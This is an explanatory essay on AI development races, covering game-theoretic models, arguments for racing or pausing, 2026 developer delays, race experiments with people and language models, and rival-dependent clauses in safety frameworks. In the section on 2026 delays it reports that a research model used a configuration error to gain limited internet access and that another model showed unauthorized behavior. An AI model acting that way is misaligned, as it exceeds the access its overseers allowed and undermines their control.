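Stafford and colleagues compare AI developers to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is somewhat behind, but close enough that a shortcut would work, has the strongest reason to cheat. Runners far behind accept that they have lost, and those who are neck and neck have too good a chance of winning fairly to risk getting caught.

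Some evidence supports this picture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which lagging players were more likely to choose unsafe development. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have chosen not to. They see North Korea as a weak state whose enmity was high enough for it to try anyway. These cases fit the model, but alliances, inspections and the threat of sanctions also affected what those countries did.

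In some models, a follower with no hope of winning can give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes one strategy in which the follower always races, while the leader goes a chosen distance past the point of safety and then pauses.

### When letting the follower catch up lowers the risk

A follower that catches up improves its chances and also learns how the technology works. In the full model, a state at level 2 can deploy the kind of system that used to be its best, with a smaller chance of disaster than it had at level 1.

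Suppose the capable follower's attempts cause a disaster 10% of the time, as in the table, and the leader's safer attempts 1% of the time. Each attempt by either side has a 40% chance of ending the race. If both keep trying and neither masters the technology first, each is equally likely to make the attempt that ends the race. The chance that this attempt is a disaster is 10/40, or 25%, if the follower makes it, and 1/40, or 2.5%, if the leader does. The overall risk of disaster is the average of the two, about 14%.

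If the follower catches up and both use the safer version, the risk is only 2.5%. The risk is also 2.5% if the follower is so far behind that it gives up, because then only the leader makes attempts. In this example, the risk is higher when the follower is behind but still close enough to keep trying.

The calculation assumes that the leader sticks with its safer version. But winning quickly also prevents the follower from causing a disaster, so a leader that sees a desperate follower might deploy its own strongest version sooner, which would push the risk above 14%.

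Stafford and colleagues prove a more general result, which depends on the enmity multiplied by the chance that the weaker technology ends the race. This product corresponds to e(p + q) above. If it is very low, nobody deploys anything before mastering it, and there is no risk. If it is moderate, the follower waits while behind, so letting it catch up makes the race more dangerous. If it is high, the follower gambles while behind, and letting it catch up makes the race safer. The proof requires the strongest version to be moderately risky, the weaker one to be quite safe, and states to learn either slowly or quickly enough. In further calculations, the same pattern mostly appears with more than two states, and also when even the highest knowledge level isn't completely safe.

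This is a poor argument for handing over a lead. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their result as general advice to narrow or widen gaps, and think reducing enmity may be more effective. A leader could also get so far ahead that a frustrated follower gives up. And helping a hopeless follower is dangerous, because it would become capable and frustrated before it became an equal. They expect that if states couldn't keep secrets, incapable followers would become capable in this way, perhaps raising the risk dramatically.

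The effect of a leak also depends on what is leaked. In the model, knowledge makes a state both more capable and more careful. But someone who steals a finished AI system's weights can deploy it without having learned how to do so safely, so there is little reason to expect that catching up this way would make the thief more careful. If a careful developer wants to make a frustrated rival less dangerous, it should share what it knows about safety, as Bostrom recommended, and not the system itself.

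### Why safer technology can invite more risk

Sharing safety methods can backfire. People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. In everyday life, this effect usually cancels only part of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a tool for exploring a related model, gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples. Risk compensation can be stronger in a race, because taking more risk also gives each side an advantage over the other.

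In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the enmity is 0.3 and the follower starts one level behind. The weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster whenever a state deploys it. The two states' choices depend on how dangerous the strongest version is. The overall risks below, calculated from this example, are for the equilibrium with the lowest risk.

| Risk of the strongest version, per attempt | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
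|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both always deploy the strongest version they can | 17% |
| 18% | The follower waits and the leader deploys the weaker version, but both would deploy the strongest one if they were level | 9% |
| 21% | Both wait, and would deploy the weaker version if they were level | 4% |

Suppose researchers lower the strongest version's risk from 18% to 16%. Both states now find it worth using, and the overall risk nearly doubles, from 9% to 17%. To make the race safer than it was at the start, the researchers would have to lower the strongest version's risk to below about 9%, half its original level.

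The jumps are sudden partly because the model gives developers only a few choices. Real developers can be slightly more or less careful, so their behavior would probably change more gradually. Modeling Cooperation regards an outright increase in risk in its own model as an edge case "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

A partial loss is more plausible. In Gan's model, having safety researchers learn 25% more each month would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies didn't react. But they do react, by moving more of their computing power into capability research, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tries, this response cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. Raising the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, again a smaller drop than if the companies didn't speed up.

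Risk compensation can happen only if a developer is able to take more risk. A developer that already builds the most powerful system it can has no precautions left to drop, so making its technology safer lowers the risk. A somewhat careful developer is more likely to use a safety improvement to go faster. Giving safety methods to a truly reckless rival may therefore do more good than giving them to a moderately careful one, provided the rival uses them and they don't also make its models more capable.

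### Where the models agree and conflict

In both Armstrong's and Stafford's models, higher enmity never makes a race safer and often makes it more dangerous. A follower that is far enough behind does little harm in either model, because the leader can be completely safe and still win in Armstrong's, and the follower stops trying in Stafford's. Since the models reach this conclusion from different assumptions, a careful developer with a long lead can rely on it as long as none of its work leaks.

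Armstrong's and Stafford's models give conflicting results for close races. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, the risk rises steadily as the gap closes. In a tie, the leader's margin is zero, so it takes no precautions and disaster is certain. In Stafford's model, a tie can be safer than a gap if enmity is high and the follower is capable.

Much of the conflict between the two models comes from different assumptions about what a developer loses by being careful. In Armstrong's model, one of two equal teams can always win by being slightly less safe than the other, so each keeps undercutting the other until no safety remains. In Stafford's model, a developer that waits still has about an even chance of winning, and it might learn to use the technology safely in the meantime. Stafford and colleagues also assume that a developer that catches up understands its system better, whereas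 in Armstrong's model more capable teams gain no such understanding.

Gan describes a tie with even less pressure to race, in which every company immediately publishes all its capability research. Nobody could get ahead, and speeding up would only bring the shared danger closer. In the model, companies then cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to almost nothing. Unlike in Armstrong's tie, no company can break this one by being reckless. But the tie requires publication to be complete and immediate, and Gan leaves out the foreign rivals who would read the results.

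A worse disaster makes developers more careful in some models but not in others. In Armstrong's and Stafford's models it does, because losing the race then looks less bad by comparison, which lowers the enmity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes that the race is already under way, that the loser gets almost nothing, and that a disaster hits both sides whoever causes it. Under these assumptions, a worse disaster doesn't make developers more careful, because its size cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with letting its rival do so.

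How much safety a lead buys depends a lot on why the rival is reckless. A rival that knows the danger but is desperate not to lose might become more careful if it drew level, as in Stafford's model. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger thinks q is close to zero, so e(p + q) is larger than both q and 2q at almost any enmity, and it will deploy whether it is behind, level or ahead. Against that rival, it is safer to rely on Armstrong's pessimism about close races.

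A rival's behavior gives some clues about how much danger it sees. A rival that never delays a release for safety, even when it is ahead of its other competitors, probably doesn't see much. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3's weights for safety work was short, but it suggests that the company sees at least some danger.

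## Deciding whether to speed up, hold or slow down

A developer can choose its own speed without anyone's agreement. In the running example, the careful developer could build the system by month 12 and needs nine more months to make it safe, while its rival needs until month 30. That leaves the careful developer four options.

| Option | What the developer does | Result if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|
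| Race | Puts everything into capabilities and skips the safety work | Unsafe system in month 12 |
| Build, then wait | Builds at full speed, then spends its lead on safety | Safe system in month 21 |
| Slow down | Builds more slowly and does the safety work along the way | Safe system in month 21 |
| Stop | Builds nothing more for now | Still first if it stops for less than nine months |

### The case for each option

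The case for racing is strongest when the rival will build an unsafe system whatever you do. Everyone then faces the dangers of that system, and slowing down only makes it more likely that the rival controls the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but set out three further arguments for it. People would get the benefits of advanced AI sooner. Safety researchers need strong models to study and work with, so slower AI progress would also slow safety research. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one. The advocates they name include Aschenbrenner and a US congressional commission that in 2024 proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

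A developer that builds first and waits afterwards can do its safety work on the real system, but it can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies the same limit to countries. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, he expects those projects to take the risks that American companies are avoiding and, if nothing goes wrong, to dominate democracies militarily.

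Slowing down from the start takes just as long but leaves less to steal. Suppose a rival steals the developer's work in month 15 and needs two months to get it running. If the developer built at full speed, the rival gets a finished system and is ready in month 17. If the developer spread the same work evenly over 21 months, the stolen model is only as advanced as one from month 8 or 9 of a full-speed project. The rival takes two and a half times as long as the developer to do the same work, so it needs almost nine more months to finish and is ready around month 26. If the rival also learns from the theft how to work as fast as the developer, it is ready in month 20, just before the developer. Some safety problems appear only when a finished system is tested, however, so the developer can't do all the safety work early.

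The case for stopping is that no realistic lead is long enough to make the risk from AI very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks this would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

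Lifland was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The point about authoritarian states is a good objection to a stop that outlasts the lead, but not to a shorter one. The developer in the example could stop for eight months and still finish first. A single company can also stop briefly, since OpenAI has twice paused some of its most advanced training. Amodei and Lifland disagree about what would happen when the lead ran out. Lifland is counting on a deal by then, or at least on learning that there won't be one.

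### Would the rival race anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four premises behind racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would let one country dominate all others, that it matters a great deal which country does so, and that somebody else is racing or probably will. They then score a country's possible outcomes, first as an advocate of racing might, and revise the scores twice.

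| Version of the scores | Neither races | You race alone | Both race | Rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The advocates' scores create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. With the final scores, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

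That is only true in a strict sense. In the last row, racing never does worse than holding back, because the two tie if the rival holds back and racing gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Any chance that the rival will race therefore favors racing, unless holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

Whether to race depends on how likely the rival is to hold back if you do. Suppose the rival is certain to race if you race. Racing then gets you a score of 1, while holding back gets you, on average, 3 times the chance that the rival holds back too. Restraint is better if that chance is more than one in three. With the advocates' scores, it would have to be more than two in three. These thresholds are rough, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of their scores.

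They give two reasons to expect restraint to work. A country that races signals to its rival that it has to race too, and a country that isn't racing can still use threats or agreements to influence one that is. They also argued in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, because governments were investing little, researchers moved freely between countries, and many leading models had open weights. That described the two governments better than the companies, since by 2026 the leading American companies were within weeks of each other.

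Leaks are one reason to doubt the premise about domination. To dominate, a country might need AI that is many steps ahead of its rival's, and it can't get that far ahead if the rival can steal each new model. A developer that says it must race because its work keeps leaking should therefore explain how it would keep any lead it gains. The rival might also sabotage the leader's data centers or take more drastic action. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop, cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

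Bauschard also objects that Amodei fears losing control of AI but assumes, when he discusses China, that the winner's AI will obey the winner. This matters for the premise about who wins, because it makes little difference whose system it is if nobody can control it.

These arguments don't settle whether to race against a rival reckless enough to race no matter what, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on it. They mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the score for "both race" falls below zero, and holding back is better even against this rival. This is the low-enmity case from the formal models.

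The scores also count a country as having lost as soon as it holds back while its rival races. But a developer that is months ahead hasn't lost anything yet by holding back, so the scores start to apply to a leader only when its lead is nearly gone.

### When a company would slow down for profit

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when companies that care only about money would slow down without government intervention. Unlike the table of scores, their model lets each company change its speed at any time and respond to the other.

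Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which you can think of as the most capable AI that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While both companies' models are below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the better model is above it, both companies face a hazard λ, the rate at which disasters occur. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The hazard can grow as the better model rises further above the threshold, but the results are easiest to follow if it stays constant.

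A company's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a smaller rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no hazard. Both prefer this when the hazard is larger than the growth they give up:

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Now suppose the rival will race regardless. A leader that slows to the threshold's speed avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. It gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and the rival doesn't slow down in return. Slowing down alone therefore pays only if

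λ > (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three ranges. For illustration, let α = 0.4 and β = 0.2 per year, and let the safety threshold rise at half of full speed.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster within a year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Under 10% | Only racing |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% to 18% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects |
| Above 0.2 | Over 18% | Only pacing |

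If profits grew five times as fast, both cutoffs would be five times as high. The companies would then race at any risk below 39% a year, and a leader would slow down alone only above 63%. Faster safety progress lowers the cutoffs, because companies then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold.

In the middle range, a company's choice depends on what it expects of its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slightly ahead of its rival slows down and lets the rival catch up if it expects the rival to slow down too, after which both stay safe permanently. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing, it doesn't slow down, because it would earn about 1.5% less than by racing from the start.

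Even in the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pause until the threshold or the follower reaches it. If the leader is half a year of full-speed progress above the threshold, and the threshold rises at half speed, the threshold takes a year to catch up. The danger continues during that year, because the model that is too capable already exists. If the threshold is far enough behind, the leader loses more than it gains by waiting, so it races forever. A company that intends to pause later may therefore find that pausing is no longer in its interest.

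Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals learn about a model only when its developer deploys it, a company can race in secret until then. Anthropic's employees, for example, had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. With the threshold rising at half speed, six weeks of secret racing would give a company a three-week lead before anyone could respond.

In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and companies that discount future profits at 30% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about three years at a hazard of 0.15, but only six months at 0.11. A few weeks of secrecy would therefore undermine pacing only if it was already barely worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay.

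A careful developer facing a reckless rival should use the higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, since a rival that sees no danger will always race. But the model includes only lost profits, so a developer that also cares about the people a disaster would kill should slow down at a much lower hazard. The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do. In practice, a developer can raise it faster by moving researchers to safety work, which is another reason to slow down.

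### What time buys and what safety costs

Estimates of how much a lead reduces risk are mostly guesses by people who have thought about it for a long time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, he would still put it at about 20%. He expects the risk to be substantially lower if the developer had a lead of two or three years and used it well. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland wants many years.

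If any of them is right, a developer with a six-month lead can make AI safer by using up that lead, but it can't make the risk small.

A leader with more computing power can also slow down without falling behind. Greenblatt suggests that democracies could use only as much computing power for capabilities as their adversary does and use the rest for safety. With ten times the adversary's computing power, nine-tenths would go to safety. He warns that once AI does most AI research, progress could be so fast that even a five- or tenfold cut may gain few extra months. And if the adversary can steal the models, it doesn't need to match the computing power the leader uses.

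The blogger Scott Alexander thinks safety measures would add very little to the cost of developing AI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) starts from the budgets of two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allows $25 million for a big company to do the same work, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise that to about 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

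Safety rules that raise costs by 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Alexander estimates that the tenfold advantage gives the United States a lead of one to two years. By that estimate, the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

His estimate could be far off without changing the conclusion, but there is a limit. Ten rules that each added 10% would shrink the tenfold advantage in computing power to less than fourfold, shortening the lead by five to ten months. He cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China could leave the United States with only about twice China's computing power, and that drop would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. He argues that safety rules might even lengthen the lead, because some require companies to protect their models from theft.

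Alexander's 1–2% estimate is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that a careful project usually needs at least six extra months, because the estimate covers testing, reporting and audits but not the delay from holding back a system that fails the tests. The nine months of safety work in the running example would use up most of a one-year lead. So his estimate is a good answer to anyone who says that following today's safety rules would lose the race, but it doesn't show that a careful developer has enough of a lead to do all the safety work it may need.

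### What the delays of 2026 achieved

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI's second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

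On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) No specific incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work.

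Anthropic will also experiment with a waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project has modeled how much these steps would delay dangerous AI. Lifland reports the median results, which come with wide uncertainty.

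| Step | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. So a 14-day wait pushes them back several times as far.

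The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run waits. Its staff and their AI tools can keep improving training methods and existing models, so the run will start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every six months, a three-month run that starts six weeks late would take about two weeks less. Anthropic would recover a third of the delay from this alone, and the delay happens only once.

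Each AI model helps to build the next, which speeds up AI progress. If every new model has to wait, researchers are always working with older tools. In Lifland's results, the delay adds up to roughly one waiting period by the time AI automates AI research. It nearly doubles by the later milestone, probably because AI does more of the research by then and weaker tools slow it more. But this assumes that Anthropic keeps up the experiment for years and applies the wait to every improvement, however small. A company could weaken the rule a lot by deciding that a new model doesn't really advance the frontier.

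OpenAI's eleven-day pause probably delayed dangerous capabilities by less than eleven days, if its other research went on as usual.

A step that delays a developer by three days barely hurts its position in a race, but it also gives everyone only three more days to prepare. So most of the benefit of Anthropic's delay must come from what its employees do in the meantime. If 100 of them work on safety for just those six weeks, they will do over 11 years of one person's work.

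The waiting period could set Anthropic back more. A delay of two to four weeks would still leave it ahead of Chinese companies that are six months behind, but might let OpenAI or Google take the lead. Whether Anthropic can keep the experiment going may depend on which rivals it considers reckless.

### When every developer says it is the careful one

Any developer can argue that it has to stay ahead because its rivals are worse. If five companies race because each believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five speed up the race.

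The argument can also serve other purposes, such as avoiding regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has cited the race with China in arguing against rules on the use of copyrighted material. Alexander complains that industry leaders talk about beating China when they want to avoid regulation, then sell China their best technology when that is profitable. He cites Nvidia's lobbying to export advanced chips, and officials who supported such exports while opposing safety rules that would reduce the American lead far less.

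Calls to slow down can be self-serving too. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government limits would mainly protect the companies already in front. In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if other leading developers stopped on the same terms. OpenAI, by contrast, argued in a report that no single lab should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That principle is reasonable, but each company sets its own pace until governments decide.

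Amodei defends Anthropic by describing what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safer practice, good researchers join because of it, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing more of them. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also says that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

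This is his own account, and he doesn't say how often they went on to adopt it. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has a strong financial reason to stay in front. Less than two weeks before it announced the delay, it had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

A developer's willingness to make the sacrifices its argument calls for is a better test than its sincerity, because two developers can each honestly believe that the other is the reckless one. It should guard its model weights, oppose sales that help the rival it warns about, and say in advance what would make it slow down. Anthropic supports strict chip export controls, but these also hold back its Chinese competitors, so supporting them takes little sacrifice.

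The most direct test is how much of its lead a developer uses for safety. A company that says it needs a lead for safety should be able to say how many months it has and how many it is using. The careful developer in the running example has an 18-month lead when its system first works, and it uses nine of those months. Anthropic's lead over Chinese companies is perhaps six months, and its waiting period would use two to four weeks of that, or at most about a sixth. That figure excludes safety work Anthropic does while building its models, so an outsider would also need to know how many of its people and chips it devotes to safety.

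## Signs that competition is wearing down safety

A developer can make every delay it has promised and still let its safety work get worse. It might test for less time, copy a rival's shortcut, or rewrite a rule that is about to slow it down. Board members, regulators and employees can each see some of this, but the evidence is much stronger for some warning signs than for others.

### Do people copy an unsafe rival?

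Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people behave in a simple race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They paired participants recruited online, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

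An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in the same round, whatever the rival did. But it raised the player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

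The rules imply these average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round.

| You | Your rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, always playing safe earns more than always playing unsafe against a safe rival but less against an unsafe one. This is the same kind of stag hunt as in Carlsmith's model of two countries. When the maximum risk is 10%, always playing unsafe earns more against either rival.

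Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that a person's appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. Both predictions failed. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, both groups chose unsafe 56% of the time after the first round.

The 10% group, added later, chose unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between the groups is hard to interpret because they played in different months and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

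The better-known results come from exploratory analyses that Domingos and Han ran after their predictions had failed. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so, which is the difference between a 50% chance and one of about 65%. But in the type of statistical model they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the factor is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). They also warn against reading the effect as causal, since each choice depends on everything both players did before.

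The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Domingos and Han fitted two full models, and being ahead significantly reduced unsafe play only in the one that took each player's first move into account (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Even in that model, the effect appeared only when both players had just played safe. A player who expected to lose also risked nothing by playing unsafe, because losers never suffered a setback. So the experiment gives only slight support to the theory that players frustrated at being behind will gamble.

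The experiment, a game with a £2 prize, suggests that a rival's shortcut tempts people to take one too, even when they have no investors to please and no country to defend. It can't show how often AI developers would do the same. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. That gives a selfish developer less reason to be careful than the players had, and a conscientious developer more. Every participant also had a rival, so there was no comparison group to show whether competition itself made anyone less safe.

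### Language models and role-players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game in an August 2026 follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of unsafe play ranged from far below the human rate to far above it.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
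| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The players differed greatly in ways these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was a weak predictor for GPT-5-nano. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

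These models are poor stand-ins for executives. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's boss from very cautious to very risk-loving, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's own appetite for risk had hardly mattered. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In detailed tests of its understanding, a small Qwen model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time.

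The follow-up also reanalyzed the human data and got almost exactly the original numbers. This confirms the calculations, but it isn't a repeat of the experiment with new people.

Role-playing exercises more closely resemble the decisions real developers face. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies through several fictional years of AI progress. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It describes races that made the situation less stable and crises that suddenly changed its course. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal.

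These patterns are plausible, but they are facilitators' observations of a game whose rules already assume certain things about how AI races work. Players may also behave more dramatically than they would at work, since the game has no real consequences for them. The exercises are more useful as rehearsals than as forecasts. For example, a company's board could play through a case in which a rival releases a dangerous model, and see which of the company's own rules its executives would want to drop.

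### Rules that depend on rivals

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. Several frameworks let the developer relax its safeguards if its rivals have weaker ones.

| Developer | Date | What the developer may do because of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Loosen its limits substantially in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor, after consulting governments |
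| Anthropic | October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Make its adoption of its own protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | Set its limits by whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is harder to argue if a rival's model could do the same |
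| OpenAI | April 2025 | Lower its safeguards in one area if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Treat its strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone |

An exception that Anthropic first meant for emergencies is now part of the basic design of its safety rules. This is probably the clearest written sign that competition affects such rules, though it doesn't show that any developer's safeguards got weaker.

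OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. The company must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released, or at least developed, a dangerous model without safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it does. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards can't prevent as much harm once such a model is available.

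This makes sense for some kinds of misuse, because refusing to help criminals with an attack achieves less if they can already get that help from another company's model. It makes much less sense for accidents. If two unsafe systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 19%, nearly double the risk from a single system. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out such cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds.

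Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. One problem is that a developer can easily stay "more protective" than a rival with no safeguards. If several developers had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above the next one's, until all were only slightly better than the worst.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause publicly. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, which has hacking capabilities and weak safeguards, would be an obvious occasion to use it.

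Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause for a similar reason, though it was responding to a problem it only expected. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the situation Anthropic fears, in which careful developers pause and the least careful ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It contains three promises about competitors. The first two apply to models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

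- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

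None of these promises applies when a reckless rival is close behind. In the running example, the careful developer has an 18-month lead when its system first works, so the first promise would require it to finish its safety work. If the rival then steals the model, the developer loses its lead and the promise no longer applies. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the promises don't cover, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment.

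*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy tied capability levels to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change to the new version as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, replies that such specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

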